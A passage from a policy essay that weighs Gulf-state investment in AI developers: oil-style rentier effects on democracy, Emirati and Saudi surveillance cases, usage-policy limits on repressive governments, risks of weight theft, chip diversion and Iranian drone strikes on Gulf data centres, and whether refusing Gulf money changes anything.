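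*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested the idea on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and found that oil exporters were less democratic both inside and outside the Middle East. Besides low taxes, Ross considered the explanation that oil money pays for jobs and subsidies that keep people content, and for police who suppress dissent. He also considered whether oil-based growth may fail to bring the social changes, such as more skilled work, that tend to lead to democracy.

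Later research mostly supports the link. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) cites a statistical review of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. The timing also fits, since dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies between 1960 and 1979. After 1979, when most oil-rich developing countries had taken over their oil industries and their rulers could spend the profits, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so.

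Ross also describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. A treatment that simulated taxation led villagers to monitor their officials more closely, while one that simulated a windfall did not. This is direct evidence for the tax explanation, though only at the village level.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute this. They followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no sign that a rise in oil income made a country less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied that oil could have had little effect before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit, and that Haber and Menaldo's result reverses when the years after 1980 are analyzed separately. Some economists have questioned whether that reversal is robust. Ross suggests that both sides may be partly right, because a high level of oil income helps rulers over many years while a short boom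 changes little.

If AI profits work like oil profits, the amount a ruler can count on every year matters more than a single good investment. MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic equals roughly $20,000 for each of the UAE's million or so citizens, although some of it may belong to outside investors. Invested at 5 per cent, the whole sum would produce $1 billion a year. Mubadala would earn about $19 billion a year at the same rate without any AI profits. Abu Dhabi's rulers therefore did not depend on taxpayers even long before ChatGPT was released. AI profits would matter more if oil income fell permanently, which these governments say they are preparing for.

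No Gulf government is known to have used AI profits to cancel a tax, raise public salaries after protests, or get through an oil slump without political concessions. Any of these would be evidence of this effect.

The region's history also gives some reason to doubt that taxes lead to representation. Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15 per cent in 2020, and the UAE began to tax corporate profits in 2023, but neither country gave voters more power. Kuwait taxes its citizens less than either, yet it had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf until the emir suspended it in 2024. In his 2001 article, Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money.

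The kind of AI industry that the Gulf develops may matter as much as its profits. Ross, following the economist Hazem Beblawi, defines a rentier state as one whose income comes from foreigners, goes directly to the state and takes few people to produce. Income from a data centre with foreign tenants, a state-backed landlord and a few hundred staff fits this definition nearly as well as income from an oil field. A software industry would employ far more skilled people, whom the government would have to keep satisfied.

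### ToTok and the spyware cases

The UAE was monitoring its critics electronically well before its companies had access to leading AI models. The case closest to today's AI deals is ToTok, a free messaging app released in 2019. The UAE restricted internet calls on WhatsApp and Skype but allowed them on ToTok, and the app soon had millions of users.

In December 2019 the New York Times, citing American officials familiar with a classified assessment, reported that the Emirati government was using the messaging app ToTok to follow people's conversations, movements and contacts. Apple and Google then removed the app from their stores, according to DW. Security researchers said the app could collect this information without any hidden flaw. Users had given it access to their contacts and microphones, and it asked for their location to show them the weather.

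Journalists have named different companies as ToTok's owner. The official developer was Breej Holding, which Engadget (2019) describes as a suspected front for DarkMatter, an Emirati cyber-intelligence company. Global Voices' *ToTok, Baz and others* (2025) attributes the app to G42. These accounts are compatible because the companies had close ties. The Associated Press found company records that listed G42 as ToTok's shareholder, and Xiao had run a DarkMatter subsidiary before he took over G42.

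According to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, connected ToTok to Sheikh Tahnoon through G42 in 2020. The Intercept also cites a former G42 engineer who told WIRED that AI analysed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious.

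ToTok's developers denied that it was a spying tool. Co-founder Giacomo Ziani told the Associated Press that he knew of no ties to Emirati intelligence, and the UAE's telecoms regulator said that the country's laws prohibit unlawful interception. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept. The American assessment remains classified, so the public evidence comes from anonymous officials, an engineer and company records. It suggests that the government probably had access to the chats, but it does not show how many people the government punished as a result.

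The evidence is stronger for spyware, which takes over a single phone, because researchers can examine the phone. Deibert (2025), Citizen Lab's director, recounts that in August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner, received a text message with a link that promised evidence of torture in the country's prisons. Mansoor sent the link to Citizen Lab instead of opening it. The researchers found that it would have used a chain of previously unknown flaws to infect his iPhone with Pegasus, commercial spyware made by the Israeli company NSO. Emirati courts sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison in 2018 for his online posts, and to another 15 in 2024.

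In 2021 an English judge found that agents of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and the UAE's prime minister, had used Pegasus against his former wife, Princess Haya, and two of her lawyers. The sheikh denied it. Marczak, who had uncovered the hacking, said there was "really no effective oversight or regulation" of such tools (Citizen Lab, 2021). Citizen Lab also found Pegasus on the phone of a Saudi dissident in Canada, a friend of Jamal Khashoggi, and traced it to an operator linked to Saudi Arabia.

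Both governments have been willing to spy on their critics and able to buy the tools from abroad. None of these tools came from a frontier AI developer.

### Does AI make repression more effective?

The best evidence on this comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest, and whether the government's purchases help the companies that sell it. The study combines three sets of records: 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, about 3 million government contracts, and the new software registered by 7,837 facial-recognition companies. About 28,000 of the contracts were between these companies and police or other security agencies.

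| Question | Main estimate |
|---|---|
| Do the police buy more facial recognition after unrest? | One standard deviation more unrest is followed by 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter |
| Does it reduce unrest? | One standard deviation more of past purchases weakens the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter |
| Do the suppliers develop more software? | About 10 more products within two years of the first such contract, a rise of 49% |
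| Do the suppliers sell abroad? | They become three times as likely to start exporting |

It would be misleading simply to compare cities that have a lot of facial recognition with cities that have little, because the police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. A storm can keep people at home or add to their hardship, and it does not depend on what the police own. An algorithm chose, from 18 measures such as rain, wind and thunder, the combinations that best predicted unrest, especially on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. The economists could then compare how cities with different amounts of facial recognition reacted to similar weather. Leaving out the control variables, their estimate is:

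Unrest = 0.92 × *W* − 0.23 × *W* × *A* − 0.01 × *A*

*W* measures how favourable the weather is to protest, and *A* measures how much facial recognition the local security agencies have bought, both in standard deviations from the average. In a city with average purchases, raising *W* by one standard deviation raises unrest by 0.92. In a city with purchases one standard deviation above average, the same change in weather raises unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less.

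Some checks suggest that facial recognition itself was responsible. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest. Surveillance cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but cameras combined with facial recognition cut the weather's effect on unrest by more than half.

The estimate is still not very precise. In the basic model it falls just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level, though it reaches that level once the model allows for differences in population. Purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, were not random, so a city that buys a lot of it may also have better informers or harsher courts. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern for past unrest or for officials' career incentives, but they could not test everything. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Most of the new products they counted were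 also small advances.

The finding about unrest probably applies in part to the Gulf, since the technology works the same way there. Dubai's police have run a network of facial recognition cameras since 2018. But street protests are rare in the UAE, and most residents are foreigners whom the government can deport, so it already has easier ways to control people. Extra surveillance may add less there than in a Chinese city.

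The finding about innovation does not apply well to American developers. The Chinese companies gained revenue and perhaps data from the police, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all of their money elsewhere. G42 is more like the Chinese companies. Its subsidiary Presight sells data analysis to governments at home and abroad, and these contracts could fund products that it then exports.

Language models would help a government differently, by reading people's messages. Suppose 10 million people each send 40 messages a day. If a person needs five seconds to read one, reading all 400 million would take about 69,000 full-time staff. At 20 tokens (pieces of words) per message and 10 cents per million tokens, a small AI model could read them for $800 a day, or a few thousand dollars including the instructions given to the model. Before such models, a security service had to choose whom to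 watch. Free Chinese models can sort messages well enough, so a government would not need OpenAI or Anthropic for this. American developers could help more with harder work, such as piecing together a dissident's network from many sources.

Proof that a Gulf government had used a Western model for repression would require a leaked contract, records of what officials typed, or a prosecution that relied on the model's output, and none has become public. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems to let staff use Claude, but the records do not show what staff use it for, which could be ordinary office work.

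### A ChatGPT for the UAE government

There is better evidence of a plan to adapt a chatbot to local speech rules. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 6 February 2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were developing a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. It would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express political views consistent with the monarchy's.

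OpenAI would further train an existing model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. OpenAI officials said the special version was for the government and the public would keep the global ChatGPT, with restrictions on content that Emirati law prohibits.

OpenAI published its rules for such adaptations on the same day. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company promises that a local version may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the user must be told what kind of information is missing and why.

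A chatbot that argued for the monarchy would seem to break the first promise. But OpenAI makes these promises for products it offers directly to consumers, and a version that G42 helps run for civil servants may not count as one. The ban on manipulation and persecution applies everywhere, whoever the customer is. Neither set of rules would probably prevent a chatbot from leaving out criticism of the ruling family.

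The claim about the monarchy's views comes from a single anonymous source, and it describes what the UAE wanted, not what OpenAI agreed to. Outsiders could test the finished version by asking it and the global ChatGPT the same hundred questions about Emirati politics, but nobody has published such a comparison. A government chatbot would also have limited power over what people believe as long as they can use other chatbots. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media because people can run uncensored models on their own devices.

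Notices about missing content are better than silent censorship, since the user at least learns that something was removed because of the law. They also make OpenAI responsible for applying a law under which people in the UAE can be imprisoned for criticising the state.

### Does prestige blunt criticism?

Famous partners can improve a government's reputation. Albergotti reports that Abu Dhabi's AI university gave Altman its first honorary doctorate in September 2025. When Altman signed the November 2026 agreements, he said that Abu Dhabi and the UAE were "setting a bold, global standard for AI integration" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The next day, the local newspaper The National published an editorial, *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), that presented the city as an example of how advanced technology and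 reliable government can reinforce each other.

Praise of this kind may benefit a ruler, but it does not show that anyone has stopped criticising him. Better evidence would be that a company or government said less about abuses after a deal, while similar ones without a deal said as much as before.

Anthropic is the most discussed example. In a May 2026 policy paper, it argued that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", and described how China uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. The Intercept pointed out in June that the paper did not mention the UAE, whose fund MGX had just bought Anthropic shares for the second time that year. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE was also "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He took the investment as a sign that Anthropic's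 arguments were more cynical than sincere. Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic has a partial defence. Its paper was about competition between countries that can train leading models, which the UAE cannot yet do alone, and a shareholder with about 1 per cent of the votes is not leading AI development. But Anthropic also objected in the paper to what authoritarian governments do with AI, and the UAE's record is as relevant to that as China's. It is harder to say whether the money caused the omission. Anthropic is not known to have campaigned against Emirati repression before MGX invested, and Google, which does not need Gulf investors, does not campaign against it either.

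The deals have also brought the Gulf states bad publicity. The Intercept wrote about ToTok again because of the Anthropic investment. The US State Department published its human rights report for 2024 after the US and the UAE had reached their chip agreement, and it still listed credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and the repression of Emirati critics abroad. The criticism did the UAE little harm, however, since the US government relaxed its chip rules for the country a year later.

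### Do the people who live there benefit?

Supporters reply that the deals improve ordinary people's lives. Stanciuc reports that officials in the Abu Dhabi food-import pilot can trace each of the AI's assessments to the rule behind it. An importer who can see which rule applies should get a quicker answer, and an official has less room to do favours for friends. In health care, a company that G42 and Mubadala set up runs hospitals and helps sequence the genomes of hundreds of thousands of Emiratis, which could help doctors find inherited diseases early. It is too soon to measure most of these benefits, but there is no reason to assume they are fake.

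The same system can both provide a service and help a government control people. Saudi Arabia's Absher app lets people renew passports and pay fines without queuing. Until the government changed the law in 2019, the app also let men decide whether their wives and adult daughters could travel abroad. Genome records could help doctors as well as police trying to identify a suspect's relatives.

Better services may strengthen a government. If people get permits in minutes and good hospital care for free, they have less reason to want different rulers. This is the spending effect that Ross describes, except that the government provides software as well as subsidies. The services improve residents' welfare, but anyone who thinks people have a right to choose their government will also see a drawback in making an authoritarian one stronger.

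In 2024, after decades of Western trade, investment and military protection, Qatar abolished its legislative elections and Kuwait suspended its parliament. This recent record is discouraging for those supporters who hope that close ties with the West will gradually make the Gulf states freer.

It therefore seems more useful to judge each use of AI separately than to approve or condemn all work with a country. Using AI to check food imports does the public some good and adds little to a ruler's power, whereas using it to search social media for insults to the state strengthens the ruler and harms the public.

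### What do the developers forbid governments to do?

The main developers set such limits in their usage policies, which customers accept in their contracts. The table shows OpenAI's rules from February 2026 and the other companies' policies as of 2025.

| Developer | Rules that would restrict a repressive government | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No persecution, mass surveillance or erosion of participation in civic life | May leave out content that local law prohibits, with a notice to the user |
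| Anthropic | No censorship for governments; no tracking of people without their consent | May adjust some rules for approved government agencies |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | Dropped a broader pledge against abusive surveillance technology in 2025 |
| xAI | General duties to obey the law and respect privacy | Little protection where the law itself is repressive |

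Anthropic's rule on censorship is the most specific. An Emirati ministry that used Claude to find criticism of the state that is illegal in the UAE would plainly break it. The ministry might tell OpenAI it was enforcing the criminal law, not persecuting anyone, and OpenAI would have to decide whether it agreed. Anthropic restricts access for companies that Chinese owners control, wherever they are based, but has no similar rule for companies that Gulf governments control.

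A developer can enforce these rules by training its models to refuse certain requests, checking how customers use them, and closing accounts. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests, apparently for the Chinese authorities. OpenAI lost little by banning these users, because they were hiding from it and were not important customers.

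A government is harder to refuse when it is also a large customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its models available for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Scientific American reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the Pentagon considered labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic showed that a developer can refuse a powerful customer, though doing so may be expensive. Its limit on mass surveillance covered only Americans, so it would not protect people in the Gulf, who have to rely on the ordinary usage policy.

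Companies also have to find out about abuses before they can act. In 2025 Microsoft reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology and reported no evidence of harm. The Guardian then revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. Similarly, a Citizen Lab researcher uncovered the hacking of Princess Haya, and NSO reportedly ended its contract with the UAE afterwards.

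Monitoring may be harder still in Abu Dhabi. Stanciuc reports that the government's permit checks run through OpenAI's local inference service, on chips inside the UAE. This keeps citizens' data in the country, a reasonable aim for any government, but it could also keep evidence of misuse there unless the contract lets OpenAI's staff inspect how officials use the models. Neither side has published that part of the agreement. No developer is known to have cut off a Gulf government for breaking its rules, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is because these governments have followed the rules or because nobody has checked.

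## How exposed are data centres, chips and models in the Gulf to theft and war?

A developer that keeps models or chips in the Gulf faces four main risks. Thieves could copy a model's weights. When OpenAI serves Emirati officials from chips inside the UAE, for example, those chips hold a complete copy of the model. A company that US rules bar from having the best chips could obtain them or use them over the internet. The host government could seize the equipment or pressure the staff. An enemy of the host government could attack the data centres, as Iran attacked Amazon's in 2026.

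### What would each risk cost a developer?

A very large model fits on a few hard drives. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection could send abroad in about 13 minutes. Developers can cap the rate at which data leaves the building, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it was doing this. At 1 megabyte a second, copying the same model would take more than 11 days, long enough for someone to notice.

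A cap does not stop someone with physical access to the machines. Encryption protects stored weights, but the chips must decrypt them before using them. Newer processors can hide the decrypted data from whoever owns the building. But in October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that gets round this kind of protection with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server.

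A developer could keep selling its model after a theft. But a thief with enough chips could run a copy without paying for the training, which can cost $1 billion or more in computing, and could remove the safeguards. The developer could not get the copy back. Its commercial loss would shrink as newer models replaced the stolen one. Other people might suffer more than the developer if the thief used the model for cyberattacks.

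Diverted chips would harm the developer less at first, especially if they belong to someone else, as they probably do at Stargate UAE. The bigger danger is that Washington would respond by withdrawing the site's licences. Even a small diversion could matter. One per cent of the 35,000 chips that the US licensed for G42 in November 2025 would have the computing power of about 880 H100s, more than a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of V3, a leading Chinese model of 2024. At similar speeds, 880 H100s could complete that training in about four and a half months.

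A developer's losses in a seizure would depend on what it owns. Microsoft has the most property at stake, since it says its plans for the UAE include more than $5.5 billion of capital spending on AI and cloud infrastructure. OpenAI, as a tenant, would lose some customers, the use of the computers, and possibly its model weights.

Outright seizure seems unlikely while the Gulf states are on good terms with Washington. Several of them took over Western companies' oil concessions in the 1970s, but oil keeps its value after a takeover, while seized chips would be out of date within about five years. The replacements would have to come from the United States, whose companies had just lost the originals. Quiet pressure is more plausible. A government could ask local staff for a customer's chats, or delay a permit until the developer changed one of its chatbot's answers.

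An attack on a data centre would interrupt service but would not normally destroy a model, because developers keep copies elsewhere. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a month's outage at a site the size of Stargate UAE's first phase would waste about $120 million of chip time, and replacing the whole phase would cost roughly $7.6 billion. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so the contract between landlord and tenant would decide who bears most of the loss.

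### Iran's attacks in 2026

On 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The strikes disrupted banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

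Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones, each with at least one data centre, so that the others can take over if one fails. The drones knocked out two of the three. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this kind of backup failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once, and describes regional and global disruption. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, writing two days after the strikes, thought the disruption was localised and limited. Amazon's later notices support Christian, at least on disruption within the region. Chan also notes that the company's guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders and could not stop missiles.

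More strikes followed in March and early April. An internal Amazon message described one zone in Dubai and another in Bahrain as "hard down" and likely to stay unavailable for a long time (Kantrowitz 2026, *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai*). Amazon urged customers to move elsewhere, expected repairs in the UAE to take several months and stopped billing for the affected services (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). Amazon therefore lost revenue as well as equipment, and its customers had to find computers in other countries. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners knows whether its contract in Abu Dhabi would divide losses the same way.

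Iran then threatened OpenAI's site, Stargate UAE. Its Revolutionary Guards had already declared 18 technology companies "legitimate targets", including Stargate UAE partners Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42 (w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026)). On 3 April Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video showing satellite images of the campus. Iran threatened to retaliate if the United States went ahead with attacks on Iranian power plants (DataCentreNews UK's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026)).

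The map in the video placed the campus near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters, which says it is not publicly known. Secrecy would have done little to protect so large a site, since Epoch AI follows its construction in satellite images. Iran is not known to have struck the campus.

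After a truce in the spring, the attacks resumed. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor any government had confirmed the claim when BTW Media reported it. Satellite images later showed damage to two Amazon data centres there, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The images support the claim of an attack but not of total destruction. Amazon's Bahrain region was already out of service, so its status page showed no new outage after the July strikes. In September, six months after the first drone attacks, Amazon's services in the Gulf were still not back to normal. A six-month outage at a 200-megawatt AI site would waste about $720 million of chip time.

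### The revised plan for the Abu Dhabi campus

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 11 September, describes how the UAE was rethinking its 5-gigawatt campus. Reuters spoke to six unnamed people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the single 26-square-kilometre site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and those holding the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The redesign also included missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power.

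Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes might affect the cost and the timetable. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details. OpenAI said it was making good progress.

These answers are compatible with what the anonymous sources said. Two of them expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site, with some added protection, and only the rest to move. Fattah and colleagues found in early September that builders had kept working there, with measures added at the height of the war to protect them. The two buildings that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had finished by early December belong to the first phase, so they are weak evidence of whether the UAE will disperse the other 4.8 gigawatts. The location of the next few buildings will be better evidence. Khazna is also about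 to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, which shows that the company can build outside Abu Dhabi.

Spreading data centres across many sites would limit the damage from any one attack. If the UAE built ten sites of 500 megawatts, a strike that destroyed one would remove a tenth of the capacity. But the country would need air defences and grid connections for all ten, and American officials would have to check all ten for missing chips. Distant sites can easily divide the work of answering customers' questions, but training one model across them is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

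Protecting the buildings is cheaper than moving them. Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that walls and shields for servers add about 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a data centre. For Stargate UAE's first phase, that would be $380 million to $530 million if the percentage applies to the full cost, including chips. Ignoring interest, spending 6 per cent of a site's value is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the whole site by more than 6 percentage points. Panels could plausibly do that against small drones and flying debris, but they would do much less against a direct hit by a cruise missile.

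So far the attacks have made American companies cautious without driving them out. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a June forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away". Amazon provided stronger evidence when it announced, even after the strikes on its own buildings, that it would provide up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028. Winston Ma, a New York University professor and AI investor, told Fattah and colleagues that the Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from the large cloud companies. He expects those companies to spread their sites more widely.

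### G42's ties to China

American worries about diversion predate the war and centre on G42. US officials feared that American technology could pass through G42 to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. Huawei, which the United States has sanctioned, supplied G42's technology infrastructure (Fortune, 2023), and G42 had a partnership with the Chinese genetics company BGI (Middle East Institute). President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon when the sheikh visited (The Decoder).

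G42 announced its break with Chinese hardware suppliers in December 2023 (Fortune 2023). Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm, took over a fund holding G42's Chinese investments. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, calls this an attempt to hide the connection. The holdings did stay in Abu Dhabi, which supports that criticism, but owning shares in a Chinese company does not give that company access to Nvidia chips. Replacing Huawei's equipment matters more for security, because a supplier that maintains a network may be able to see the data passing through it.

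In October 2025, the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation, which Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* summarises. According to the newspaper, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, which China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology reportedly included software for optimising a missile's flight. The newspaper's sources did not establish whether G42 knew about the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The Senate Democrats describe the technology as American, but Middle East Eye does not.

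The episode predates G42's break with its Chinese suppliers, so it is not evidence that the break was insincere. But it shows that guarding chips is not enough, because useful software can leave a country without any hardware moving. No published evidence shows that G42 has passed advanced Nvidia chips to China. The 2025 agreement between the US and the UAE also limited the need to trust G42. Of up to 500,000 chips a year, 400,000 were to go to UAE sites run by American companies and 100,000 to G42.

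### What did Microsoft and G42 promise?

Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024 came with what Microsoft (2024) describes as a first-of-its-kind binding agreement that gives assurances to the US and UAE governments. The agreement sets standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the following month that the company could seek damages from G42 through arbitration in London rather than rely on Emirati courts. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

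Security and reporting conditions like those in the later chip licences generally require an operator to check who its customers are, control who can enter the building or log in, record how people use the chips, and account for every chip. In February 2026 G42 announced its own framework for these controls as part of Pax Silica, a State Department programme to secure the supply of AI technology. The Senate Democrats object that G42 is helping to write rules it will have to follow. The objection has some force when a company's past conduct is the reason for the rules, though companies in many industries help to write technical standards.

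These measures work best against smuggling. The 35,000 chips licensed for G42 would fill nearly 500 racks, each weighing more than a tonne, which an inspector can count. Remote use is harder to detect, because a barred Chinese company could rent computing time through a subsidiary or a front company in a third country, and the operator would have to work out who the real customer was.

The assurances are weakest against the UAE government itself. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the company that gives them and is also national security adviser to the UAE, which might one day want to break them. A London tribunal could award Microsoft damages for a lost building, but Microsoft would have no way to get back a copied model.

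### How far does the defence go?

American companies will operate many of the sites, which defenders of these projects cite as a safeguard. OpenAI and Oracle are to run Stargate UAE, so their employees, not G42's, should control who can log in. That makes it much harder for G42 to copy a model secretly or rent out spare computers. It protects less against people with physical access to the machines, which G42 could gain because one of its companies builds the site. It would not stop Emirati police from entering the site or Iranian drones from striking it.

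Developers can also keep their most sensitive models in their home countries. This is the best protection against theft from Gulf data centres, and it limits what a host government could seize. But it has a commercial cost, because large customers want the latest models and some, such as ADNOC, will run them on computers inside the UAE. Developers can easily keep unreleased models out of the region, but released models with secret weights are also worth stealing.

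The third argument is that democracies also have thieves and saboteurs, which is true. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. Two years earlier, an employee of one of Mistral's customers had leaked the weights of an older Mistral model. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's systems and concludes that no company could yet stop a determined effort by the most capable states. Most of those attacks do not depend on the country the data centre is in.

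Democratic governments can take control of companies as well. For several weeks in autumn 2025, the Dutch government gave itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker. But a company in the Netherlands can go to a court the government does not control. In the UAE, where the rulers hold ultimate judicial authority, a developer would have to rely on the US government or foreign arbitration.

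This third argument is therefore a better reply to the claim that models are safe at home than to the claim that they are less safe in the Gulf. A site in Abu Dhabi faces insiders and hackers, as a site at home does, but also a host government with few legal limits and a hostile neighbour that has already hit similar buildings. The war risk could fall quickly if Iran and its enemies made a lasting peace, but the host government would still have power over the site.

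### Does taking investment create the same risks?

| Risk | Developer only takes Gulf investment | Developer runs released models in the Gulf | Developer trains or stores its newest models there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | No copy in the region to steal | Released models | Unreleased models too |
| Diversion of chips | None of its chips are there | Part of a customer-service site | Part of a large training cluster |
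| Seizure or pressure by the host | Pressure only through future money | Loss of local service and customers' data | Loss of research capacity as well |
| Physical attack | No damage to its computers | Interrupted service in the region | Interrupted training, with few spare chips elsewhere |

Amodei's distinction between Gulf investors and Gulf training clusters is sound on security grounds. An ordinary shareholder has no access to a company's model weights, and if a missile hit MGX's offices, Claude would keep running, though Anthropic might lose a source of money. The distinction would no longer hold if an investor obtained technical information or the right to place staff in the company, but US investment reviews are designed to catch such arrangements.

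Selling to Gulf customers could bring Anthropic's model weights into the region more easily than selling shares to Gulf investors could. Anthropic can serve Gulf customers from data centres in other countries, but a ministry that insists on keeping its citizens' data at home would need a copy of Claude on local chips. Anthropic, or a cloud company acting for it, would then have weights in the region without having built anything there.

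OpenAI is in the middle column because of its announced plans for Abu Dhabi. xAI would be the most exposed if it trained models at the Saudi site it has planned with Humain. That site would be at least two and a half times the size of OpenAI's first phase, and Iran also attacked Saudi Arabia in 2026.

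## Would refusing the money change anything?

People who defend taking Gulf money often argue that refusing it is pointless. If Anthropic turns MGX away, they say, MGX will buy more of OpenAI. Anthropic will then have less to spend, its rival will have more, and Abu Dhabi will own as much of the AI industry as before. Philosophers call this a replaceability argument, because it relies on the claim that if one party refuses to do something, another will do it instead.

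The argument against refusing the money holds only if the fund would spend it on a rival, and the rival would not take less from other investors as a result. The company that refuses must also be unable to raise the same sum elsewhere, and its refusal must have no other useful effects, for example on staff or the law.

A little algebra shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose a company refuses an amount *X* and replaces a fraction *r* of it from other investors. The fund puts a fraction *g* of the refused money into a rival, and a fraction *a* of that is money the rival would not otherwise have raised. The gap between the two companies' budgets then shifts in the rival's favour by:

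*X* × (1 − *r*) + *X* × *g* × *a*

If the replaceability argument is completely right, *r* is 0 and *g* and *a* are both 1, so refusing $5 billion costs the company $10 billion relative to its rival. If the company replaces 90 per cent of the money and *g* and *a* are each one half, the shift is only $1.75 billion, about 1.4 per cent of what OpenAI raised in March 2026.

These fractions are also related, because they depend on how many investors are available. When investors are plentiful, a company that refuses the money can easily find others, and its rival would have filled its funding round anyway, so refusing costs the company little and gives the rival little help. When investors are scarce, refusing is expensive and does help the rival. But a government also has the most leverage over a company that accepts its money when investors are scarce.

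### Could rivals absorb the money?

OpenAI could certainly use more money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That would make OpenAI's loss about $13.6 billion, and $5 billion would cover roughly five weeks of losses at that rate.

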